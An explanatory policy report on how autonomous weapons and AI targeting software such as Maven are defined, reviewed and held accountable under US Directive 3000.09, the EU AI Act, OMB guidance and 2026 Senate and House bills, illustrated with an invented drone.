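# Rules, internal review and accountability for high-risk autonomous systems

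## The systems, the people in charge and the three kinds of constraint

A high-risk system is a machine or program whose errors or misuse can deprive people of their lives, liberty, livelihood or basic rights. Some are weapons that find and strike targets without a human choosing each one. Others are programs that rank people or places for an official to act on, such as welfare claimants to investigate for fraud or buildings to bomb. Governing these systems is difficult because engineers, testers and commanders settle in advance many questions that a soldier or caseworker used to answer case by case, so the person nearest to the harm may have decided very little when something goes wrong.

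Much of the vocabulary comes from the United States, which has had a published policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, since November 2012. The Department of Defense rewrote the policy in January 2023 as *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). In June 2026 the White House issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered another update within 90 days. The definitions used here come from the 2023 version.

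### Weapons, sorted by what the human does

The American categories depend mainly on the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets, and much less on how advanced the technology is, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. Selecting means identifying the individual target or particular group to attack, and engaging means attacking it. Such weapons predate the current interest in AI. From the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone could detect and destroy enemy radar transmitters. The Just Security article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* calls it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. A newer candidate is Russia's V2U, an attack drone that reportedly uses AI to pick its targets when jamming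 has cut the radio link.

An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon that a human watches and can stop. The Pentagon's definition requires that the operator be able to end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", so the operator needs enough time to intervene as well as a way to stop the weapon. Anduril, an American defense company, has marketed its Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission while one person supervises. But its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision on each attack. Crews therefore reportedly run a weapon that could be autonomous as a semi-autonomous one.

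A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it dives on a target and explodes), were semi-autonomous. The operator flew the drone and chose the target, and the guidance system could finish the pursuit even if the link to the operator failed. "Fire and forget" missiles and remotely operated armed drones are also semi-autonomous, as Human Rights Watch (2023) notes.

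Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous therefore depends on how precisely a human has chosen the target. The Department of Defense accepts "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as a specific target group, but not a model of tank, because that is a type of target, and a weapon sent to find any example of a type selects the target itself.

Outsiders often cannot tell how autonomous a weapon is by looking at it. A 2021 United Nations report described the use in Libya of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had operated autonomously. Its manufacturer disputes this and says a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes. Either account could be true of the same hardware, depending on its settings and orders.

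### Decision-support software and Maven

A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or cases, while a human formally decides. The best-documented military example is the Maven Smart System, software that the American company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an attempt to use software to detect and label objects in drone and satellite imagery. Cameras were producing far more footage than analysts could watch.

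*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, gives the fullest public description of how the system works. Maven combines data from many sources on one map. US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition models search satellite pictures and live drone video and put yellow boxes around possible targets. When a user selects one, the software proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, comparing the time each would need, its distance and its fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same system.

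OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an early version of this sequence at a 2020 exercise in North Carolina. A program scanned satellite images and suggested a target, a decommissioned tank. Soldiers confirmed that it had the right object, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. Users can now also question the data in ordinary language through large language models. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, cites reports that in the 2026 war in Iran the Pentagon used AI even for the lawyer's job of evaluating whether a strike would be legal.

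Maven has made targeting much faster. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army targeting team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. In the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, US forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times what had been possible before. By then every US regional command was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

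Maven's accuracy is harder to judge. CSIS holds that the system can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous, but gives no current error rate. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites early tests in which Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In snow, Maven's rate fell to 30%. The software has improved a great deal since those tests, but they show that performance can fall sharply when the weather changes, which an average score would hide.

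How much the human decides is also in dispute. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", in a statement quoted by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Many people share that work, and planners may have prepared some targets long before, so the average does not show how long anyone looked at a given target. But at that pace, a formal human decision may involve little scrutiny, particularly since people tend to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it.

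Maven's role may also be growing. In March 2026 the Pentagon's second-ranking official, Steve Feinberg, ordered that it become a permanent program with its own line in the defense budget. A former senior defense official warned in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) that the military could then start "doing targeting off of it" instead of having it propose targets for human review. (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to connect its sensors, weapons and commanders.) CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that software which selects targets and directs force without an operator should itself count as an autonomous weapon.

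### Three kinds of constraint

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects (distinction) and not to launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage (proportionality). They must also do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be the wrong one (precautions).

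These duties are rules, meaning limits set in advance on what people may do with a system. Rules can be set out in a treaty, statute, policy or contract. Internal review is a check on a system or a particular use of it, carried out before or during that use by people inside the organization that wants to go ahead. Accountability means that someone must explain afterward what happened and, where there was fault, face discipline, prosecution or a claim for compensation.

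In the first days of the war in Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab. Officials have not publicly attributed the strike to an AI error. According to reporting that Just Security cites, commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence was out of date. The Pentagon had not publicly completed its investigation when Just Security described the case in the summer of 2026, so this account may change.

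If the reporting is right, the rules were in place, since a school in ordinary use is a civilian object and an attacker must verify the target. But those rules could only make a difference if someone noticed that the information was old. Someone apparently did, and the warning still failed because the commanders could set it aside. Reviewers who cannot halt a strike are effective only if commanders expect to be held accountable for ignoring them. Accountability is not enough on its own either. It comes too late for the people in the building, and an investigator needs a rule to judge the decision by and a record of who received the warning.

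### Who can stop what

Eight kinds of people apply these constraints. Their titles and exact powers differ between countries; where the table is specific, it follows American practice.

| Person | What this person can stop | Where the power ends |
|---|---|---|
| Legislator | A whole class of weapon or use, by passing a law or refusing money | Cannot halt a single strike, and may learn of a policy change only after it takes effect |
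| Minister (in the US, the defense secretary and senior officials) | The development or fielding of a system, by refusing approval | The same office may hold the power to waive the review |
| Lawyer | A system or an attack that would be unlawful, by advising against it | Usually advises while someone else decides |
| Tester | An inadequate test plan, and the progress of a system that fails | Approving officials decide what to do with the results |
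| Commander | Any use of the system by the forces under command | Cannot extend the system to uses that lack approval |
| Operator | One attack, by not selecting the target or by ending the engagement | May have no way to intervene once an autonomous weapon is on its way |
| Supplier | Its own part of the work, by refusing to sell or by setting terms | The customer may find another supplier |
| Investigator | A repetition of the harm, by establishing what went wrong | Arrives afterward and depends on records and access |

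People lower in the chain of command have narrower powers and act faster. A legislature may need years to ban a class of weapon, while an operator may have seconds to stop one shot. The lawyer's position is the least settled. Under Directive 3000.09, the officials who approve certain autonomous weapons must first verify that a legal review is complete. This gives the reviewing lawyer real influence, but the officials sign the approval. If the lawyer finds a way to call the system lawful, the review no longer blocks it.

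Suppliers have twice challenged the Pentagon over Maven, but neither refusal ended the program. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. In 2026 Anthropic, whose model Claude had supplied Maven's language functions, refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose, insisting on its own limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk and reached agreements with other AI companies. A senior Pentagon official conceded that replacing Claude on classified networks was slow.

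Everyone in this chain remains part of it when software takes over some of the work. The White House memorandum of June 2026 keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for civil-liberties and privacy obligations "at every level of command", and existing law holds people and states responsible for military operations whether or not those operations use AI. In practice, it is hard to trace a bad outcome to a person when old data, a wrong output and a hurried approval each contributed to it.

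### An invented example: the drone

The following sections use one imaginary example, a small armed drone bought by an army. Before each flight, a commander draws a square on the map, ten kilometers on each side, and sets a two-hour limit. Within those limits, the drone searches by itself, compares its camera images with stored images of military vehicles, and attacks anything that matches closely enough, without human approval of the individual attack.

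The square comes from another program at headquarters, which combines satellite pictures, intercepted radio signals and older reports into a list of likely targets, with the most probable first. A planner works down the list and proposes where to send the drone.

The drone is an autonomous weapon system, because "military vehicles" is a type of target and no operator has chosen a particular vehicle. If the army adds a video link and a way to abort, it becomes operator-supervised. If an operator selects one column of tanks before launch and the drone may attack only that column, it is semi-autonomous, although even this category can be unclear. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent against a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. The formation scatters before the swarm arrives, and the Pentagon's definition does not settle whether the swarm may hunt the separate tanks. The ranking program,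 taken alone, is a decision-support system like Maven.

For the drone, distinction depends on whether its software can tell an army truck from a farmer's. Nobody is on hand to weigh proportionality when a bus pulls up beside the truck, so the commander has to judge in advance which civilians are likely to be anywhere in the square during the two hours. Precautions concern the size of the square, the time limit, the age of the reports behind the list and whether the drone can be called back. Even a drone that works as intended can kill the wrong people. If the army left a village last week and the report is ten days old, the drone will be sent where the only trucks belong to farmers.

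## Deciding which systems the rules cover

Before anyone asks whether the invented drone is safe or lawful, someone has to decide whether the rules apply to it. That decision often settles the outcome, because a system outside a policy isn't reviewed under it, however much harm the system could do. The organization that wants the system usually makes the initial decision.

Rule-makers decide which systems to cover in three main ways. Rules based on technical function cover any system that can do a certain thing, such as choose its own targets. Rules based on intended use cover systems according to what their owners plan to do with them. Rules based on possible harm cover systems whose errors would seriously harm people, whatever the technology. Directive 3000.09 combines function with intended use, while the main civilian rules in Europe and the United States are based primarily on possible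 harm.

### Broad and narrow definitions of an autonomous weapon

In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026) call the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon the standard view and note that the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch hold versions of it. Read literally, the definition covers much old equipment, including missiles that home in on radar, systems that shoot down incoming missiles, and landmines. Lundgren and Wood point out that it would even cover a trained attack dog.

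In 2017, Britain's defense ministry went to the other extreme and reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". In the same document, it said it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. Lundgren and Wood think the ministry chose the definition so that it could say this. The ministry softened the definition in 2022. Under the 2017 wording, the invented drone would not be autonomous, because it only matches camera images against stored ones and does not understand what the commander wants.

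A United Nations expert group agreed in 2026 on a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons. It follows the American definition but adds that the weapon can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood argue that this addition narrows the category less than it seems to, because a system built only to destroy missiles can kill people when the debris falls on a town. They would keep a broad basic definition and add qualifiers for each purpose, such as whether the weapon attacks people or equipment.

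In rough outline, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 starts with a broad definition and then excludes particular technologies and uses. Anyone who copies the definition without the exceptions gets a wider rule. A 2026 U.S. Senate bill repeats the directive's definition almost word for word.

### What Directive 3000.09 leaves out

The White House's 90-day deadline for updating the directive ran out in early September 2026. The details here come from the 2023 text, which excludes seven things altogether:

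- cyberspace capabilities, autonomous or not
- unarmed platforms, such as surveillance drones
- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator steers by hand, for example by laser or wire
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

Some of these exclusions are easy to defend. An unguided shell does not select a target, and the operator of a wire-guided missile controls it all the way to the target. Excluding mines is harder to explain on functional grounds, since a mine attacks whoever sets it off, with no operator involved.

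The directive has excluded cyber systems since 2012. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive, defended the exclusion when the department published the rewrite. He told reporters that other policies already governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add a cyber requirement to this one. His defense is reasonable if those policies address human judgment and unintended targets in a similar way. But the exclusion depends on the means of attack, and software that disables a hospital's power supply can kill people, just as a missile can.

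The last exclusion matters most for decision-support systems. A program that only recommends targets is not obviously a weapon system, so the directive does not clearly cover it. This boundary looks odd because the glossary includes among semi-autonomous weapons those that use autonomy to point out possible targets to an operator or to prioritize targets already selected. The directive therefore covers software that does this inside a weapon, but may not cover similar software on a headquarters computer.

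The directive also has limits on when review begins and which agencies it covers. Senior review first takes place before "formal development", which follows early research and preliminary design. In January 2023, Horowitz stressed that the directive does not cover science and technology work, Breaking Defense reported. At that time, even the most advanced autonomous weapons programs were still experimental. The directive binds only the Department of Defense, as *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School, points out, so it would not cover an armed drone operated by the CIA.

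### Four uses that escape senior review

A weapon can be inside the directive and still avoid its most demanding step, senior review, in which top Pentagon officials must approve a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The Department of Defense exempts four kinds of intended use:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons, provided they have no mode in which they are intended to work as autonomous weapons.
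2. Operator-supervised weapons that defend a base with people in it, or a ship or vehicle with people aboard, against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle unaided. They may select only materiel (equipment) as targets.
3. Operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations, again only against materiel.
4. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, for example by disabling electronics.

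The second exemption fits the systems that warships use against incoming missiles. Waiting for a human to approve each shot could get the crew killed, and the targets are mostly machines. The third exemption is looser because it does not require the attack to be fast or massive, and there may be nobody aboard the vehicle being defended. It will cover more weapons as militaries deploy more uncrewed boats and aircraft. Limiting the targets to "materiel" gives people limited protection, because a crewed aircraft is also equipment.

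Exempt weapons must still go through testing and a legal review, and their design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They do not need approval from three senior officials outside the program. The program must document why it qualifies for an exemption before formal development and again before fielding. A working group of Pentagon officials can advise on whether a weapon needs senior review, but only if the military service or agency behind the weapon asks.

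Before the 2023 rewrite, Horowitz confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that no part of the Pentagon had triggered the full review in the directive's first decade. Perhaps nobody had wanted to build a weapon that needed it. Developers may also have designed their weapons to fall under the exemptions, in which case the policy influenced designs without ever producing a review.

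The directive is less strict than public debate often suggests. It bans no weapon, and the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the 2012 version. The 2023 text does not contain it either.

### Semi-autonomous by doctrine alone

Intended use also decides a weapon's category. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if it is "intended" to attack only targets the operator has chosen, even if it could attack others.

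Some fire-and-forget missiles, for example, lock on to a target only after launch, when the seeker in the nose switches on and searches for one. The missile has no information about which object the operator intended to hit. The directive still treats it as semi-autonomous if crews follow tactics that make it likely that only the intended target will be in the seeker's view at that moment. Human control over the choice of target therefore depends on the crew's procedures. If a crew fired the same missile carelessly into a crowded area, the missile would select the target instead of the operator.

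In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine sent small drones against airfields deep inside Russia. Operators selected the final targets on their screens, but Just Security describes drones that could also adjust their flight after losing the radio link, identify and prioritize targets with their own cameras, and detonate without a further command. According to the article, some weapons, reportedly including Anduril's Altius, can now operate fully autonomously, but armies field them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone".

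There is a sound argument for classifying weapons by how they will be used rather than by what they can do. An operator who picks each target and can decline to attack is making the legally relevant decision, even if the weapon could select and attack targets without an operator. Regulating by capability would require senior officials to review many weapons that nobody plans to use autonomously.

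The weakness is that doctrine is easier to change than hardware. Suppose the army buys the hypothetical drone with its free-search function locked and orders operators to choose every target. The drone could then enter service without senior review. If jamming later cuts the video links, a commander will be tempted to unlock the function. The directive forbids this without senior approval, which the drone never received. It also requires senior review from the start if the designers intended a weapon to have an autonomous mode, even if it also has a semi-autonomous one. These safeguards depend on an honest account of what the designers intended and on somebody noticing when practice changes.

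### Europe's list of high-risk uses

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines two groups of high-risk systems, based on the harm they could do to health, safety or fundamental rights. The first is AI that is, or is part of, a product that the law already requires an outside body to check for safety, such as some medical devices. The second is a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Providers of high-risk systems (the companies or agencies that develop them or put their name on them) must manage risks, keep records, and design for human oversight, among other duties.

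A place on the list is not final. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. It must meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a human has already completed
- it detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it
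- it does preparatory work for an assessment

The provider makes this judgment about its own product. It must write down its reasons before selling the system, register the system, and show its reasoning to national authorities if they ask. The authorities can overrule the judgment, but only after reviewing it.

This power has one firm limit. A listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate them. For example, a program that ranks welfare claimants to help officials decide whose benefits to reclaim is high-risk because it evaluates individual people. It is still high-risk if its maker describes the ranking as preparatory because a caseworker opens each file and decides.

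The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whoever makes it. The exclusion depends on how the AI is used, so if a police force borrows a military program for ordinary police work, the Act applies to that use. The exclusion covers the use of AI with the most obvious potential for harm, which EU governments kept under national control and international law.

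Under the Act as adopted, the high-risk duties were to start on August 2, 2026 for the listed uses and August 2, 2027 for regulated products. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. On that timetable, a provider's judgment under Article 6(3) has little practical effect before the end of 2027.

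### "High-impact" AI in American agencies

The closest American counterpart is memorandum M-25-21, which covers the government's own civilian uses of AI. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued it in April 2025. It defines AI as "high-impact" when the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to government services, or health and safety. Agencies must presume that the uses listed in the memorandum are high-impact, though an agency may conclude that a particular system does not meet the definition.

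This test treats decision-support software very differently than Directive 3000.09 does. If an official mainly relied on a program's output, the program stays in the category even if the official signed the decision. It is hard to prove what the official relied on, because an agency can describe a risk score as one factor among many even when caseworkers almost never depart from it.

Agencies must follow minimum practices for high-impact systems, including testing before use, an assessment of likely effects, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these practices for a system if the officer finds in writing that the practice would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB, and the agency must publish a summary. If the agency instead decides that a system is not high-impact,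 the practices don't apply, so there is no waiver for outsiders to examine.

M-25-21 does not apply to national security systems. In its June 2026 memorandum, the White House ordered a separate policy for those systems within 90 days and asked that it match the civilian requirements as closely as possible, but only "to the extent appropriate".

### Should targeting software count as part of the weapon?

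The main American dispute over scope concerns programs like Maven. Two proposals would extend Directive 3000.09 to software, and they would cover different things.

CSIS proposes counting software that selects targets and directs force by itself as an autonomous weapon. The directive's own test is who selects the target, so CSIS argues that the rule should apply wherever the selection happens. That is increasingly in the software that combines sensor data and assigns drones to targets. In Ukraine, drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions, and both sides are building software to coordinate them. CSIS wants the United States to experiment with autonomy sooner, and sees a better definition as part of fielding it properly.

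This proposal would still not cover software that leaves the final choice to a human. If Maven works as its users describe, with a person selecting each target and weapon, it would not count as an autonomous weapon.

The House Armed Services Committee went further in its version of the 2027 NDAA, the annual defense policy law. According to a summary in JED (2026), a trade journal on electronic warfare, Section 1513 would have the Pentagon update its policies, including the directive, to cover AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. The updated policies would cover Maven even when a human is in charge. The bill was apparently still open on October 22, 2026, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to add strong safeguards.

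In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute said that planners used to ask software how to hit targets they had already chosen, but in the war in Iran they also asked it which targets to attack. A traditional planning staff has many specialists who can catch one another's mistakes, Clark said, while it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached its answer. If software takes over the specialists' work, those informal checks will be lost, and a rule that covers only the weapon will not replace them.

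The case against a wide definition is mostly practical. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former Air Force chief information officer, told the magazine that the use of AI in planning calls for congressional oversight. But he warned that controls could cause the military to miss opportunities, and that the hard part would be loosening them in time as the software improves. "Materially influence" is also vague, since a weather forecast can materially influence an attack. And if Congress required senior review for such programs, frequent software updates could be a problem, because a substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms can require a new review.

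These objections are stronger against sending every planning tool to the Pentagon's top officials than against covering such tools at all. The House text calls for guidelines, which can be lighter for a map than for a program that ranks buildings to bomb. A Senate committee has taken a different approach. Its bill, described in Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, spells out what human judgment over a weapon requires, such as a way to stop it and records of how it selects targets. The argument that a human decides anyway is weaker. It holds only if the person has the time and information to disagree with the program, which is what a review would test.

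### The invented drone under each scheme

The drone as first described searches for any military vehicle in its square, so it needs senior review. Adding a video link and an abort button makes it operator-supervised but does not exempt it, because it still searches for targets. The second exemption would apply if the army used the supervised version only to protect a staffed base by intercepting incoming drones. The first exemption would apply if an operator chose one column of tanks before each launch and the drone had no autonomous mode.

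| Scheme | The drone as first described | The ranking program at headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Autonomous weapon, needs senior review | Probably outside, as it is not a weapon system |
| British definition of 2017 | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| UN expert group's definition of 2026 | Lethal autonomous weapon | Outside, as it attacks nothing |
| CSIS proposal | Autonomous weapon | Outside while a planner decides; inside if it starts sending drones to attack by itself |
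| House bill | Covered | Covered, as it recommends targets |
| EU AI Act | Excluded while its use is purely military | Excluded while its use is purely military; high-risk if police use it to profile suspects |
| M-25-21 | Excluded as a national security system | Excluded here; high-impact if a civilian agency mainly relies on it to decide whom to investigate |

Every definition written for weapons covers the drone, except the old British one. They differ on whether they cover the ranking program, and in the example of the abandoned village, the fatal error begins in that program, with the ten-day-old report. Officials reviewing the drone could ask about this, since the directive requires a plan, before a weapon enters service, for monitoring changes in its data inputs. But the directive would not clearly require anyone to test the ranking program itself.

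## Setting limits on use and exceptions to them

After deciding which systems a rule covers, its drafters must decide what people may do with them. They can ban a use, or allow it if a human plays a large enough part. They must also decide who may make exceptions, and whether to write the rule as a policy, a statute or a treaty.

Five bills introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2026 take different approaches to limits and exceptions. Elissa Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* in March. By mid-June, Kirsten Gillibrand had followed with the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, Mark Kelly with the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, Chris Coons and Jack Reed with the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, and Adam Schiff with the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*.

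| Bill | Main rule for autonomous weapons | Ways around the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gillibrand | A ban, apart from a few listed kinds | Congress approves a named weapon for three years |
| Slotkin | No lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision" | The defense secretary signs a waiver for up to a year |
| Coons and Reed | No lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Ten exceptions to the bill's other requirements |
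| Schiff | A designated commander keeps "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" | No waiver, but a list of excluded systems |
| Kelly | Commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility" | No waiver, but key duties depend on the weapon's design |

### Bans and standards

All the bills except Kelly's would keep AI from taking over the launch of nuclear weapons, and the Senate Armed Services Committee put a similar ban in its version of the 2027 NDAA. A flat ban is easy to agree on when hardly anyone wants to do what it forbids. According to Arms Control Today, the committee banned the use of AI for the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon but left out Gillibrand's ban on using it to select nuclear targets. The committee's text would therefore still allow AI to draw up the list of targets on which a president acts.

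Only Gillibrand's bill contains a general ban on autonomous weapons. It would bar the Pentagon from developing, buying, fielding or using them, apart from a few kinds such as operator-supervised weapons that defend a base against incoming attacks. The invented drone would be illegal from the design stage onward. Officials would find it hard to argue that the ban doesn't apply, because it depends on what the drone does and not on how well someone supervises it. The drawback is that the army would have to go to Congress before it could build a prototype and find out how often the drone mistakes a farmer's truck for an army truck.

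Slotkin, Coons and Reed also phrase their rule as a prohibition, but it works as a standard, because nobody can tell whether a weapon breaks it until someone has decided what level of human judgment is appropriate. A standard can cover weapons its drafters did not foresee, but it also gives much power to whoever interprets it, which for a military rule is usually the Pentagon.

### How much the human must do

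The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" comes from Directive 3000.09 and sets no minimum. American diplomats said at UN talks in 2018 that the right level varies with the weapon and the circumstances, and that judgment does not require manual control. A commander who decides where, when and against what to send the drone may therefore exercise enough judgment before takeoff, even if nobody sees the truck it hits. Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign-policy magazine, quotes a critic of Slotkin's bill who objects to requiring "appropriate" judgment without clearly defining the word.

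Many governments and campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British advocacy group Article 36 popularized from 2013. In most versions, the person using the weapon must understand how it will behave where it is used and be able to intervene in time. The test therefore depends on the particular attack as well as the weapon's design. A ten-day-old report and a search area of 100 square kilometers would count against the drone, because the commander could not say what it was likely to find. But governments have never agreed on a definition, and Just Security finds no comprehensive one in any of the Senate bills.

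In Just Security's view, Kelly's "ultimate human responsibility" comes closest. Despite the name, Kelly's bill defines it as a commander's or operator's ability to understand the weapon's operational context, to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force", and to ensure that the weapon complies with the law. This is more concrete than the other two phrases, and it seems to rule out a drone that nobody can call back.

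The bill requires supervision, a way to intervene and manual control under jamming only "when appropriate given system design" and as far as practicable. If engineers design a drone to fly without a radio link, they can argue that the design makes intervention inappropriate. Congress could close this gap by deleting the qualifier and listing the weapons that need an exemption.

The wording in Schiff's bill, "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control", sounds the strictest. The bill assigns all three to a "designated commander", the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the weapon, so an investigator would always have a senior officer to question. But that officer may be running a whole theater of war and cannot personally control each of a thousand strikes a day. In practice, the officer would exercise control by setting limits in advance.

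The bill's safeguard against lost communications is more practical. An uncrewed weapon that loses its link may attack only targets that an authorized human has already selected. The wording is still open to argument, because the clause refers to "general classes or specific types of targets" as well as individual ones. The drone's commander could therefore claim to have selected "military vehicles" before launch.

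In July, three House members from both parties introduced another version, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), it would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses. The "or" means the weakest of these is enough, and a person watching a screen arguably provides oversight. For the first five years, commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. In the abandoned village, a recent patrol report would show that the army had left, but one written before the army left would also satisfy the requirement.

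### Who can make an exception

Two of the Senate bills give Congress a role in exceptions, but congressional inaction has opposite effects under them. Under Gillibrand's bill, a weapon outside the listed kinds stays illegal until Congress enacts a joint resolution that names the weapon and its missions. The defense secretary must first explain why a semi-autonomous weapon could not do the job. The resolution goes on the chamber's calendar after 20 days, even without the committee's consent.

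Under the Coons-Reed bill, the defense secretary can exempt a weapon that no human continuously monitors, after finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. The exemption takes effect unless one of the congressional defense committees objects within 30 days, so it can take effect without any committee acting on it.

The other exceptions in the Coons-Reed bill are also wider than they look. They free a weapon from the bill's review and from its general duty to exercise human judgment. They also appear to remove the testing duty, since that duty covers only systems that fall under the bill's main policy. Directive 3000.09, by contrast, still requires testing and a legal review for the weapons it exempts. The ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgment would still apply to weapons exempted under the bill, as would the directive for as long as the Pentagon kept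 it.

The same bill's Coons-Reed clause would let the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, who is responsible for developing weapons, waive an updated legal review when the military deploys a weapon in a real conflict or for a "compelling national interest". The waiver is supposed to be temporary, but it can last longer than a year and has no stated end. By contrast, the 2023 directive lets the deputy defense secretary waive senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review.

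Slotkin's waiver has a more demanding condition. Only the defense secretary can sign it, and the secretary must certify to Congress that extraordinary circumstances require it and that the chance of "a result inconsistent with commander intent" is no higher than the documented error rate of trained human operators doing equivalent work under equivalent conditions. The waiver covers only the limit on autonomous weapons, so the bill's bans on nuclear launch and on certain domestic surveillance have no exception.

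Comparing a weapon's error rate with that of human crews gives officials something to measure, although proving an error rate is difficult. It also recognizes that tired and frightened people attack the wrong targets too. But a weapon with the same error rate as human crews can do more harm if it carries out more attacks. If human crews carry out 50 attacks a week and get 2% of them wrong, they make one mistake a week. A weapon with the same error rate that carries out 1,000 attacks a week makes 20.

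The condition also measures errors against what the commander intended rather than what the law allows. If the drone destroys an army truck and kills the passengers of the bus beside it, the attack may match the commander's intent and still be disproportionate.

A more basic problem is that the secretary needs this waiver only for a weapon used *without* appropriate human judgment and supervision, and few secretaries would want to put that in writing. The rule is loose enough that a secretary could more easily conclude that very little human judgment is appropriate for the weapon, and so avoid needing a waiver or proving an error rate.

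Schiff's bill has no waiver, but it contains a contradiction that could serve as one. If the secretary cannot attest that a weapon already in service complies, the Pentagon must "immediately cease all use" of it. Yet the repair plan the secretary sends to Congress must include any justification for "continued use" in the meantime. In wartime, the Pentagon would probably rely on the second provision to keep using the weapon.

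Schiff would tighten two of the directive's exemptions from senior review. A semi-autonomous weapon would qualify only if it lacked the capability to work autonomously, whatever its makers intended. A drone with a locked free-search function, which can be exempt today, would therefore need review. A weapon that defends a base or a crewed vehicle would lose its exemption if its engagement zone included a densely populated area or essential civilian infrastructure.

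### The 2027 defense bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting its version of the NDAA on June 10. Section 1647, which the Republican majority accepted into the base text, largely follows the Coons-Reed bill and also includes much of Kelly's bill. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Kelly added the phrase "ultimate human responsibility" to the committee's bill. The section therefore requires both "appropriate levels of human judgment" and weapons that allow "ultimate human responsibility".

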